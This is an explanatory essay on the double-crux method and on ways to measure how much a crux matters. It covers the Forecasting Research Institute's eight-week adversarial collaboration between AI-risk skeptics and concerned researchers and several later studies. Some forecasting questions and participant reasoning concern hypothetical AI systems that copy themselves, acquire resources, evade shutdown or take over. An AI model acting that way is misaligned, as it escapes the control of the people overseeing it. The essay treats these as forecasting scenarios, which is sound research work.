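Most of the evidence on the method comes from the experience of people who teach it. The main published numbers come from Dan, who collected questionnaires from 124 workshop participants. They had paired up, chosen something they disagreed about and tried the method for about 20 minutes, with staff nearby to help. On average they rated the value of the conversation at 7.8 out of 10, and 49% said they had found a double crux.

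If the true rate were 5%, about six of the 124 participants would have found a double crux, but 61 said they had. Participants could choose their topics and ask for help, so their true rate may have been higher than 5%. They were also beginners judging their own success, and some probably counted any important consideration as a crux.

People who said they had found a double crux rated the conversation only modestly higher than the rest did (8.1 compared with 7.6). The gap was twice as large between people who had easily found an interesting disagreement (8.1) and those who hadn't (7.1). Having something interesting to disagree about may have mattered more than finding the crux of it, though these are only correlations.

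Lewis compares such ratings to testimony from satisfied customers of alternative medicine. Participants had often paid a lot to attend and enjoyed the company, and the staff who judged the method had helped invent it. Even honest people in that position would probably report good results from a method that did nothing.

No controlled trial of double crux appears to exist, and Sabien acknowledges in the chapter that the method "has yet to receive formal study". The closest substitute is an informal comparison at one workshop, where half the participants learned double crux while Sabien talked with the other half about what makes conversations go wrong or well. The double-crux group did noticeably better when they later tried to resolve disagreements. But only that group had learned to turn a disagreement into specific predictions, which may explain the whole difference. A fairer test would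 teach both groups that skill, but teach only one to look for a shared crux.

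## Measuring how much a crux matters

Sabien's definition makes a crux all or nothing and doesn't account for how likely each answer is. The Forecasting Research Institute needed a scale to rank the roughly 250 ideas it had collected for cruxes about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues use two measures. Both start from an ultimate question, which is a large and distant question such as whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

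Value of information (VOI) is how much a person expects the answer to a nearer question to change their belief about the ultimate question. Value of discrimination (VOD) is how much the answer can be expected to narrow or widen the disagreement between two people, based on their forecasts.

### Value of information

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate value of information (VOI) with an invented forecaster, Alice. She gives a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will try to copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it does, she will raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28%. If it doesn't, she must lower it to about 15.7%, so that the weighted average of the two estimates stays at 20%.

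The size of each change is its relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a belief that moves from *p* to *p′*, it is

*D* = *p′* × log(*p′* ÷ *p*) + (1 − *p′*) × log((1 − *p′*) ÷ (1 − *p*))

with logarithms to base 10. Forecasters can be scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, and *D* is the improvement in that score that Alice would expect from replacing her old forecast with her new one. It comes to 0.00797 if the crux resolves yes and 0.00266 if it resolves no. VOI is the average of the two, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is:

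0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00266 = 0.0045

This number means little without something to compare it with. The most informative question Alice could ask is the ultimate question itself, which would take her to 100% or to 0%. Its VOI is the entropy of her current belief, a standard measure of uncertainty:

0.2 × log(1 ÷ 0.2) + 0.8 × log(1 ÷ 0.8) = 0.217

Her crux therefore has 2.08% of the maximum VOI, which is similar to the figure for the concerned participants' best cruxes. Small changes score very low on relative entropy, since halving a small change cuts its score to about a quarter. In percentage points, Alice expects the crux to move her estimate by 5.6 points on average, while learning the truth about the catastrophe would move it by 32. By that measure, her crux has about 17% of the maximum value.

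Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. But raw relative entropy is nearly nine times as high for the second move. The first is larger only when each is divided by the person's maximum, at about 5% against 0.8%, so the percentage of the maximum is better for comparing people who start far apart.

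*Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025) gives the formula as computer code that labels its result as bits, but bits require logarithms to base 2. Alice's 0.0045 is about 0.015 bits. The percentage of the maximum is the same in either unit.

A more serious weakness is that VOI measures how much people expect to change their minds, which they may misjudge. They may also interpret the question differently. Suppose a forecaster has to estimate the chance of catastrophe if the US passed a strict AI law. The law might reduce the risk, but its passage might also be a sign that AI had become alarming enough for Congress to act. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants took both into account, so someone whose estimate rises doesn't necessarily believe the law would do harm.

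### Why a skeptic cannot expect large changes

Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance has much less uncertainty to resolve than Alice. Their maximum VOI is about 0.0034, compared with 0.244 for someone at 25%. This difference follows from the arithmetic and doesn't show that skeptics are stubborn.

The chance that the crux and the catastrophe both happen can't be greater than the chance of the catastrophe alone. This limits how high anyone's estimate can go if a crux resolves yes:

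estimate if yes ≤ current estimate ÷ probability of the crux

If a skeptic's estimate is 0.1%, a crux with a 50% chance of happening can raise it to at most 0.2%, and one with a 10% chance can raise it to 1%. Only an event the skeptic considers very unlikely could alarm them, and no crux can lower their estimate by more than 0.1 percentage points. Alice, by contrast, could go from 20% to 100% after an event she thinks has a 20% chance of happening.

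A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% is therefore contradicting themselves if they also say, "I'd be at 10% if AI started resisting shutdown, and there's a fair chance that it will." Pointing this out may be more useful than making another argument about AI, because the skeptic has to revise at least one of the three estimates.

### Red flags

People who argue about AI risk often use "crux" for any event that would change their minds a great deal, however unlikely. Rosenberg and colleagues call such an event a red flag if it would make someone much more worried, and a green flag if it would make them much less worried.

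One red flag for the skeptics was a pair of AI disasters by 2030, the first killing at least 10,000 people or doing $1 billion of damage, and the second, within three years, about ten times as bad. The median skeptic would go from 0.1% to 1.3% if this happened, but gave it only about a 0.2% chance. If it didn't happen, the estimate of someone with these figures would barely change, falling from 0.1% to just under 0.098%. A green flag for the concerned participants was a theoretical solution to aligning AI with human goals. It would take their median from 25% to 2%, but they gave it only a 5% chance by 2030.

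A red flag is worth agreeing on in advance, because people who have said that an event would alarm them will find it harder to dismiss it afterward. But studying a question with high VOI is a better use of a researcher's time, because they can expect to learn something whatever the answer is.

A red flag can still have a high VOI if enough of a person's worry depends on it. In another study by the institute, one forecaster who put the risk at 0.1% gave a 0.5% chance that AI systems would be shutting large numbers of people out of ordinary life by 2030, and would raise the risk estimate to 10% if that happened. That scenario therefore accounted for 0.05% (0.5% × 10%), or half of the forecaster's total risk. The question had 25% of the maximum VOI, twelve times Alice's share.

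### Value of discrimination

VOD needs a measure of how far apart two people are. Rosenberg and colleagues ask how much each person's logarithmic score would improve if they switched to the other's forecast and the other turned out to be right, and add the two answers. This is relative entropy calculated in both directions. For two estimates *a* and *b* it simplifies to

disagreement = (*a* − *b*) × (log odds of *a* − log odds of *b*)

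VOD is the current disagreement minus the disagreement expected once the question resolves. The question is a convergent crux if VOD is positive and a divergent crux if it is negative.

Their main example uses a skeptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael, who both took part in an eight-week study of people who disagreed about AI risk. The crux is whether METR or a similar organization will conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown.

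| | Blake's estimate | Yael's estimate | Gap in percentage points | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| If the crux resolves yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| If it resolves no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

Blake gives the crux a 15% chance of resolving yes and Yael gives it 31.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues combine these by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 22.17%. The expected disagreement is then

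0.2217 × 0.696 + 0.7783 × 0.401 = 0.466

This is a fall of 5.3%, which matches the published 5.35% apart from rounding. The published results also give the fall in percentage points, with the gap narrowing by 1.22 points, from 22.7 to 21.48. But weighting the plain gaps in the table gives 21.66, a fall of about 1.0 point. The published 21.48 seems to come from taking 5.35% off the 22.7-point gap, though that percentage was calculated on the other scale.

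Almost all the change is in Yael's view, and she does not expect her view to change on balance. The disagreement doesn't shrink at all if it is calculated with her probability for the crux, but it shrinks by nearly 10% with Blake's. The 5% figure is a compromise between these results, which differ because Blake expects Yael to be reassured and she doesn't.

The same is true of every convergent crux. If two people give the crux the same probability, each expects their own estimate to stay the same on average, so they can't both expect to end up closer together, and VOD can't be positive. They can expect to converge only if they disagree about how the crux will resolve, which Sabien's definition of a double crux already requires.

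How the two probabilities are combined matters more when they are far apart. In an example from the technical appendix, one person is 99% sure that AGI will arrive and puts the risk of doom at 60%. The other gives AGI a 1% chance and doom 1%, but would also put doom at 60% if AGI arrived. Their disagreement is 1.28 now, and would fall to zero if AGI arrived or rise to about 1.5 if it didn't. Averaging their probabilities of AGI gives 50%, which produces a VOD of 0.52, about 40% of the current disagreement. That average is far from either person's view, since the first is nearly certain that the disagreement will vanish and the second that it will grow.

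Mismatches like this can be worth betting on. Rosenberg and colleagues recalculated the skeptics' VOI using the concerned participants' probabilities for each crux. For the question about copying and evading shutdown, the median VOI rose more than a hundredfold, because the concerned participants expected the answer to change the skeptics' views much more than the skeptics themselves expected.

### Searching for better questions

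These measures can only rank questions that somebody has thought of. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find better questions. They interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The ultimate question was whether AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100.

Each interviewee named an event, typically by 2030, that would make extinction noticeably more likely. They then assumed it had happened and named another event for a later date, such as 2050, and perhaps a third. The result is a conditional tree, in which each branch shows how the risk changes if an event does or doesn't occur. A team of writers turned the events into 75 questions precise enough to resolve.

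Eight skeptical forecasters, all but one of them officially superforecasters, rated the 75 questions, spending about a minute on each. They then spent about 20 minutes on each question on a shorter list. They also rated some of the most popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets. The survey software checked their answers against the limit described above and prompted them to revise any that broke it.

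| Question | Where it came from | Average share of maximum VOI |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world's response does little to prevent a repeat | Interviews | 6.34% |
| By 2030, AI systems stop many people from voting, traveling or using their money | Interviews | 3.55% |
| By 2030, extinction-level pathogens will soon be cheap and feasible to make, according to experts | Interviews | 1.37% |
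| By 2030, an AI passes for human in a test set up for a well-known bet | Forecasting site | 0.27% |
| A question about language models and chess | Forecasting site | 0.00% |

Among questions that resolve in 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.025). Among those that resolve from 2050 to 2070, the ratio was eleven, but with so few questions and raters, the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.10).

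Popular questions are a weak baseline, because people answer them out of interest in the subject and nobody chose them for how informative they are about extinction. The study is good evidence that trying to find informative questions works better than not trying, but it doesn't show that conditional trees work better than other methods, such as asking the same experts for a list of questions.

The rankings within the table are much less reliable, and none of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant. Most of the 3.55% for the question in the second row comes from the forecaster who would go from 0.1% to 10%. The other seven averaged about half a percent. The one-minute ratings were also a poor way to choose questions for experts. As a check, McCaslin and colleagues had picked one question at random from those that did badly in that round, and a separate group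 of experts rated it second among the questions for 2030.

The method also takes a lot of effort. More than 20 interviews and 75 carefully worded questions yielded only a handful that the raters thought mattered, and the experts were much keener to suggest questions than to rate them. McCaslin and colleagues recommend asking fewer questions per interview and suggest that language models or paid crowds could do part of the work.

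Rating questions one at a time can miss how much several would matter together. Seven of the forecasters also considered all 16 combinations of answers to four leading questions. Their average risk estimate would be 10.7 times as high if all four had the worrying answer, and 0.3 times as high if none did. By this stage their average had risen from 0.25% to 0.94%, because two of them had roughly quadrupled their estimates since the earlier survey. The increase may be due to events in the intervening months or to thinking through the scenarios.

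A shared list of questions also assumes that everyone divides up the subject in the same way. In Molly's example, Arjun thinks about how competent institutions are in general, while Bernice judges a government separately in each crisis. Two questions that are nearly the same to Arjun may both be essential to Bernice. Molly suggests that each of them put probabilities on the other's tree, which would show whether they disagree about the numbers or about which questions belong on the tree.

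### Can language models find cruxes?

Molly also ran an early test of having a model write the questions. At a forecasting conference in 2023, half the people wrote crux questions for topics such as the share of married couples in 2050 who will be same-sex. The other half rated these questions, along with others from a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task, without knowing which ones the model had written. The model's questions scored as more informative on average, though Molly calls the tournament very small.

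*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test that checks proposed cruxes against real events. It uses 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, where the price of a bet serves as a probability. Eight language models were given up to ten news articles on each question and asked for a crux that would resolve within a particular 30-day window. Another model then determined when and how each crux had resolved. The score was the relative entropy between the average market prices in the 24 hours before the crux resolved and the 24 hours after.

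The average of that score over many cruxes estimates their average VOI, provided the market is well calibrated and the cruxes cause the price changes. The score for a single crux isn't that crux's VOI, because only one of the two answers happens and nobody sees how the price would have moved after the other.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits. A crux that resolved at a random hour would have averaged 0.007, because prices move anyway. Picking the biggest movement in each window with hindsight would have averaged 0.129, but no forecaster could have foreseen all of those movements. Only the three most advanced models did significantly better than random timing. Scores correlated strongly with general ability (0.90 across the eight models), so models released since then may well do better.

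Small differences in a question's wording had a large effect on its score. One market question was whether anyone would return the jewels stolen from the Louvre in 2025 by the end of that year. Claude Opus 4.6's question was whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect, and the price moved by 0.135 bits when they made two arrests. DeepSeek-V3.1's question was whether police would arrest and charge a suspect. It scored only 0.002 bits, because the charges came four days later, when the market had already reacted. Double crux has a similar problem, since two people who agree on the right subject can still choose a test that gives them almost no information.

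Claude's cruxes also helped other models forecast. When Dai and colleagues told three of them how the cruxes had resolved, the models' average Brier score on the market questions improved from 0.198 to 0.176. But unrelated news may have moved some of the prices. The method also works only for questions that have a market and resolve soon, so it can't measure how a crux changes beliefs about extinction by 2100.

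*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) asks whether a model can foresee what its own forecasts will depend on. A model that forecasts the same event many times will reason differently each time. The paper defines the model's cruxes as the questions on which those forecasts take different sides and whose answers could have changed the conclusion.

In one study, a model predicted the cruxes for each of 59 college basketball games, then forecast each game nine times. The finished forecasts were compared in pairs to find the actual cruxes. For Iowa State against Kentucky, one predicted crux was whether free throws would be decisive, but the forecasts actually differed over such things as whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

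To compare the two lists, they grouped questions that meant the same thing and counted how many groups contained questions from both. The overlap was 13.4%, compared with 39.2% when they shuffled the labels "predicted" and "actual" at random. For 15 Metaculus questions on topics such as politics and economics, the figures were 39.9% and 70.9%. The predicted cruxes were therefore mostly about different things from the actual ones. Asking for more specific cruxes didn't raise the overlap. Taking the cruxes from a single finished forecast worked better, but in basketball it still missed many of them.

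The models that predicted the cruxes were mostly small, and for the Metaculus questions the model hadn't seen the search results that the forecasts relied on. Reber and colleagues also count every crux equally. A model could miss most of the points on which its forecasts differ and still name the one with the highest VOI, but they did not test for this.

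## An eight-week test with AI skeptics and AI-concerned researchers

Blake and Yael are pseudonyms for two of 22 people who spent April and May 2023 trying to find out why they disagreed about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the project as an adversarial collaboration, a joint study by people who disagree, to find out what would change either side's mind.

In an adversarial collaboration, scientists with opposing views agree on a test beforehand. Usually they criticize each other's studies after the results are in, when both sides have something to defend. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* gives the example of the Transparent Psi Project, which brought together supporters and critics of extrasensory perception. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) recall in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* that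 Kahneman championed the method too. The participants in the AI risk debate had no experiment to agree on, so they looked for events by 2030 that would change their minds about the risk by 2100.

### Who took part and what they did

The institute chose 11 skeptics from its 2022 tournament, nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had seemed thoughtful and easy to work with. It then looked for 11 people likely to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. It began with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and ended up with AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject.

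In this study, an existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, either of which had to begin before 2100. A collapse meant that the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below one million.

The skeptics prepared by reading Holden Karnofsky's essay series on why this might be the most important century in history. Most of them also attended three question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Rosenberg and colleagues describe no equivalent preparation for the concerned participants, so the skeptics probably heard more of the other side's case. The skeptics also worked a median of 80 hours, compared with 31 for the concerned participants.

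Every two weeks, each participant had a one-hour video call with someone from the other group. Each tried to summarize the other's view, and then they looked for cruxes together, usually with a moderator. They also argued on an online forum. Participants and organizers suggested about 250 possible cruxes, and the organizers turned the most promising into 33 forecasting questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of these questions, and about an hour on each of four others that were worded more carefully.

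For every question, the participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened. The organizers calculated the chance of catastrophe if the event didn't happen.

### Small changes, often for outside reasons

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

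The ratio between the medians fell from 250 to about 170. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but only two or three of these changes seem to have come from the discussion. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to pay attention to AI risk. Three of the six gave the political response as their reason, including one who went from 60% to 30%. A fourth had learned that humanity's record with other human species was less bleak than they had thought. A fifth gave more weight to futures in which AI takes over without killing everyone, and the sixth gave no reason.

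Five skeptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, one kept the same estimate and one corrected a typing error. One skeptic went from 0.4% to 1.1% after considering a dangerous period in which AI was gaining control but was not yet clearly superior to people. Another realized that a collapse beginning before 2100 would count even if the last people died much later. A third had been adding to a forecast of 0.2% to allow for uncertainty. Working through Carlsmith's premises had given this person a figure about a hundred times lower, and they settled on 0.1%.

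One skeptic started with a forecast of one in a hundred million, then asked how likely it was that events in the next seven years would change that number. The skeptic put the chance at about 50% and thought the change would almost certainly be upward. This suggested that the forecast was already too low, so the skeptic multiplied it by ten, and later by ten again. The logic was sound if the skeptic expected a large change, because an event with a 50% chance can at most double a coherent forecast.

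No participant changed sides, but the most worried skeptic finished at 2% and the least worried member of the concerned group at 2.4%, so those two nearly agreed. The skeptics' own estimates differed by up to a factor of 20,000. The medians therefore make the dispute look more like a clash between two positions than it was.

### Whether the two sides understood each other

Critics of the 2022 tournament had suspected that superforecasters dismissed AI risk because they had never taken in the arguments for it. That is hard to believe of the skeptics in this project, because when everyone listed the three best arguments on each side in a closing survey, the lists matched well. Concerned participants knew that skeptics thought extinction would take many steps, that killing everyone would be hard and that the case for concern was mostly theoretical. Skeptics knew that the other side was worried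 about fast progress, companies' incentives to hurry and the difficulty of controlling AI's goals.

Skeptics were much more likely than concerned participants to say that the need for caution about terrible outcomes, however improbable, was a strong argument for concern. A skeptic can accept that argument without raising their estimate of the risk. Several skeptics did consider their own low estimates alarming, and one said that a 1% risk was high.

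Rosenberg and colleagues call this evidence of mutual understanding "moderate" in one place and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems fairer, because the researchers themselves judged how well the summaries matched. Having outsiders guess which side wrote a summary would be a harder test. Some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them. Still, ignorance of the arguments can't explain much of a 170-fold difference that remained after the skeptics had worked a median of 80 hours.

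### Searching for cruxes before 2030

The two groups may have disagreed about the risk only because they expected different things to happen soon. If so, they should have agreed more once they assumed that a particular event had occurred. The table gives the median answers for six of the questions.

| Event by 2030 | Chance (concerned) | Chance (skeptics) | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Skeptics: risk if yes / if no |
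|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
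| AI solves a famous mathematical problem | 10% | 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.1% |
| The US government requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The groups disagreed most about how likely compulsory testing was, but the median person on each side said it wouldn't affect their view of the risk. The skeptics' low estimate is odd, since many of them expected society to respond well to danger from AI. Perhaps they expected society to respond only once the danger was obvious.

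The best convergent crux was whether AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, this question would do more than any other to bring the two closer, counting its quick and longer versions together. The next-best question ranked first for only seven pairs. Even so, the top question would remove only about 5% of the disagreement between a typical pair, such as Blake and Yael.

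Participants also moved in opposite directions on this question, which the medians don't show. Five concerned participants would raise their estimates by 5 to 20 percentage points if the answer was yes. But Ume would drop from 60% to 3%, reasoning that an AI that could do all this and let testers see it would probably be one that people had already made safe. Among the skeptics, Kim would go from 0.02% to 5%, fearing a self-copying program that nobody could hunt down. James would hardly worry, since the abilities might be weak and people would respond with better safeguards.

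The strongest divergent crux was whether at least three of five well-known alignment researchers would say that their estimates had halved. Soares, who criticized Carlsmith's estimate as too low, is one of the five. The median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6% if this happened and rise to about 32% if it didn't. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered wouldn't change their estimates at all. One of them, Gus, explained that these researchers thought so differently from him that he need not change his mind just because they had changed theirs.

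In Rosenberg and colleagues' example pair, the expected disagreement grows by about 10%. Riley starts at 30% and would go to 15% or 33.8%, while Claire stays at one in a billion. Claire's figure appears to be the typing error, which its author later corrected to one in a million. With the corrected figure, the increase would be about 11%. The increase depends much more on Claire's near-certainty that the researchers won't change their minds. Riley gives a 20% chance that they will, and expects the gap in percentage points to stay the same on average.

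Among the questions that resolve by 2030, skeptics said they would learn most from a change of mind among superforecasters, and the concerned from one among alignment researchers. Each group was looking to people like its own members. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that this is mere conformity. If people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably seen something that would persuade you too. But a crux like this gives little indication of what they would have seen, so the other side has nothing to investigate.

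### The next thousand years

The groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. At a participant's suggestion, the organizers also asked about six bad outcomes over the next thousand years. Three were kinds of extinction caused by AI, and a fourth was the loss of at least half the human population. In the other two, a typical country's average life satisfaction would fall below 4 out of 10, through either human misuse of AI or AI itself. (The figure was about 5.7 in 2020–2022.)

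| When one of the six happens | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within a thousand years | 60% | 70% |

In the study's most surprising result, shown in the last row, the concerned group put the chance of serious harm at 40% and the skeptics put it at 30%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) made the skeptics' concern about the next thousand years its main point. The skeptics' 30% is rough, because medians need not add up. Their figures for the three periods sum to about 40%.

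Much of this agreement comes from counting lesser disasters. By 2100, the groups differ about 170-fold on existential catastrophe but less than fivefold on the six outcomes combined. Extending the deadline to 3000 reduces that second ratio to about 1.3. The skeptics' 7.6% also mostly reflects a different worry. They gave a 4% chance to misery caused by people misusing AI, for example in a global surveillance state, twice the concerned group's figure. The median probability of AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100 was 12% in the concerned group and about 0.02% among the skeptics.

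Skeptics also thought an AI catastrophe that left some survivors was unlikely. The median skeptic gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the median concerned participant gave 32%.

The organizers also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future. The median answers were 2045 for the concerned and 2450 for the skeptics, three of whom said never. The skeptics expected this to happen long after AI had overtaken people at most mental work, partly because some important tasks might resist automation for a long time, as driving has, and robots might lag behind software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop such AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with 4% for the concerned.

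Part of the 405-year difference may come from the wording of the question. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether AI would count as having displaced humans if people took advice from AI systems that served them well, or gradually turned themselves into AI. Participants who agreed about how powerful AI would become could still answer the question differently.

### Two starting points

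Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to differences that go beyond AI, such as whether to start from how slowly the world usually changes, as the skeptics did, or from the fate of large mammals, as the concerned group did. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the skeptics thought the extraordinary claim was that humanity would soon end, having survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was that humanity would survive alongside something much cleverer.

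A person's starting point also determines which probabilities they multiply. Teshi, a concerned participant, noticed that skeptics listed everything that must go wrong for humanity to die out, multiplied the probabilities and got a low risk. Concerned participants listed everything that must go right for humanity to survive, multiplied those probabilities and got a low chance of survival. Carlsmith and Soares disagree in the same way. Neither group can settle the dispute by estimating its own steps more carefully, because they disagree about which outcome should count as the default.

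This account is plausible, but the project didn't test it directly. It rests on what people wrote and on the failure of the other explanations, but that failure could also leave room for personality, professional training or social pressure. Rosenberg and colleagues mention, for instance, that skeptics were better at meeting deadlines. They don't know whether such traits influence anyone's view of AI.

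### How much weight the study can bear

With 11 people in each group, one unusual person can change a median. Rosenberg and colleagues tested how much the rankings of questions depended on chance by randomly resampling the participants thousands of times. A few of the concerned group's top questions stayed near the top, but the order of most of the skeptics' questions was largely due to chance. The organizers had also recruited people because they disagreed and could explain their views, so the results reveal little about how far apart AI researchers and forecasters usually are.

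Ten-minute forecasts were unstable too. In one, the median forecast that the US would adopt at least four of 12 proposed AI policies was 15% among skeptics and 65% among concerned participants. Participants later had an hour to forecast whether the US would adopt at least five of the same 12, which is a harder condition to meet. The skeptics' median rose to 50%, while the concerned group's fell to 36%. The second forecast had a slightly later deadline, but that can hardly explain why the skeptics' median more than tripled.

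A bigger problem is that people imagined different things when they assumed an event had happened. The most informative question for the concerned group was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, though this question does not appear in the rankings for 2030. Ten of the 22 participants said such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely and four said it would make no difference.

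Vincent's estimate would rise to 60%, because Vincent thought AI that powerful would be dangerous. Stella's would fall to 1%, because the small print excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, and Stella took such growth to mean that people had learned to control very powerful AI. They agreed about what would happen to the economy in that case but disagreed about what it would mean.

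The project had no shared model for these answers. Participants rated each question separately, so nobody knows how they would respond to several surprises at once. Going through Carlsmith's premises together might have shown more precisely where Vincent and Stella disagreed. But everyone would have had to accept his way of dividing up the problem, and some would have objected.

Rosenberg and Karger's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), the version published in the journal *Risk Analysis*, has the subtitle "Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration", where the 2024 report had "the potential and pitfalls". The change seems right, because eight weeks of well-organized discussion clarified much of the dispute but resolved very little of it.

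### Scientists who tried the same method

Participants in adversarial collaborations usually change their beliefs little, even when the projects produce new data. Isch and colleagues surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects, mostly in psychology and economics, and asked whether either side had changed its beliefs. About 34% described a change, 24% said there had been none and 41% said it was complicated. Nobody said the results had favored their opponent, and five complained that their opponent hadn't changed their beliefs enough.

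These figures probably make the method look more effective than it is, because the researchers had contacted 87 people and no one who had abandoned a project replied. The AI project had a higher rate, with 15 of its 22 participants changing their estimates for reasons other than a typing error, but the two rates aren't really comparable. Someone who goes from 21% to 18% would probably tell a survey that they hadn't changed their mind.

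Scientists still found the work worthwhile. All but two said they would do it again, though a third of those willing had reservations, and most thought the result was better than their usual research. They had often learned when each theory held. One neutral arbiter who supervised such projects said that both sides had usually exaggerated beforehand. Experiments can reveal this exaggeration by finding conditions in which each theory works, but the participants in the AI project had only each other's arguments and the news.

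Agreeing on a test also has a drawback. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which comes from an adversarial collaboration on theories of consciousness, warns that a test on which every theory makes a prediction may be peripheral to what the theories are about. The AI questions may have had a similar problem. Those that resolve by 2030 are easy to score, but the two groups disagreed mainly about what happens after that.

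### The questions in December 2026

Nearly all the crux questions run until 2030, but one already seems to be settled. The question was whether AI would be responsible for solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the problems David Hilbert posed in 1900, or the Collatz conjecture, a simple-looking puzzle about whole numbers. AI would count as responsible if researchers at Open Philanthropy judged that people had found the key pieces of the solution by prompting an AI system.

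The solutions of the Navier-Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis in autumn 2026 appear to meet this description. OpenAI's agents completed the Navier-Stokes solution, and Claude supplied a crucial suggestion for the Riemann proof, so "yes" is the natural answer. People also contributed a lot to both, so the judges could still argue about what counts as a key piece.

The skeptics had given this a 20% chance and the concerned group only 10%, so the result favors the skeptics by a factor of two. Evidently, being more worried about AI did not mean expecting it to be better at mathematics. Williams asks whether the Riemann proof is a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". In 2023, the median participant in each group would have considered it a weak one. The median skeptic's estimate would not have changed, and for the median concerned participant, the question's value was less than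 a third of one percent of the maximum on the study's measure.

But they had agreed only that a solution by 2030 would hardly matter. The solution came more than three years before then, and someone who had imagined it happening in 2029 might reasonably take this as evidence that AI is improving faster than they thought.

The Riemann proof also bears on whether, by the start of 2030, AI could reliably write bug-free programs longer than 10,000 lines. Skeptics gave this a 70% chance and the concerned group 65%. The proof's code is far longer than that and passed its checks, but one success under an expert's guidance doesn't show that AI can do this routinely.

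On another question, both groups gave a 5% chance that at least 15% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem. In Epoch AI's results for 2025, the share naming technology of any kind was still below 1%.

The two questions that participants cared about more will take longer to resolve or need more evidence. A survey in 2030 will determine whether superforecasters have become more worried. They now expect faster progress than they did in 2022, but they could still put the risk of extinction far below the required 5%.

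The best convergent crux is met only if evaluators find by the end of 2030 that AI has all three abilities, in the real world or in a close simulation of it. An AI that broke out of one test would not be enough. Two concerned participants thought evading shutdown would be the hardest part, because an AI copying itself across rented computers would leave records that people could trace. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought one of the requirements would take a team of human engineers if the model needed specialized hardware.

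The institute could now use the mathematics question to check whether people can predict their own changes of mind, as all these calculations assume. It could ask the same 22 people for their estimates again, and ask how much the mathematical results had contributed to any change. There is some reason to doubt that people can make such predictions, because the concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would barely affect their estimates, yet within weeks three of them had become less worried because of the political response to AI.

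## Cruxes named in public debates about AI

People who argue about AI in public have to find their cruxes without the moderators, pseudonyms and eight weeks that the participants in that project had.

Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find the crux of their disagreement in autumn 2021. Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, expected AI to transform the world gradually, though very fast by historical standards. Yudkowsky expected life to look fairly ordinary until an abrupt end. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Hanson had argued for gradual change against Yudkowsky in 2008. The pace matters because gradual change would give people weaker systems to learn from and more time to respond.

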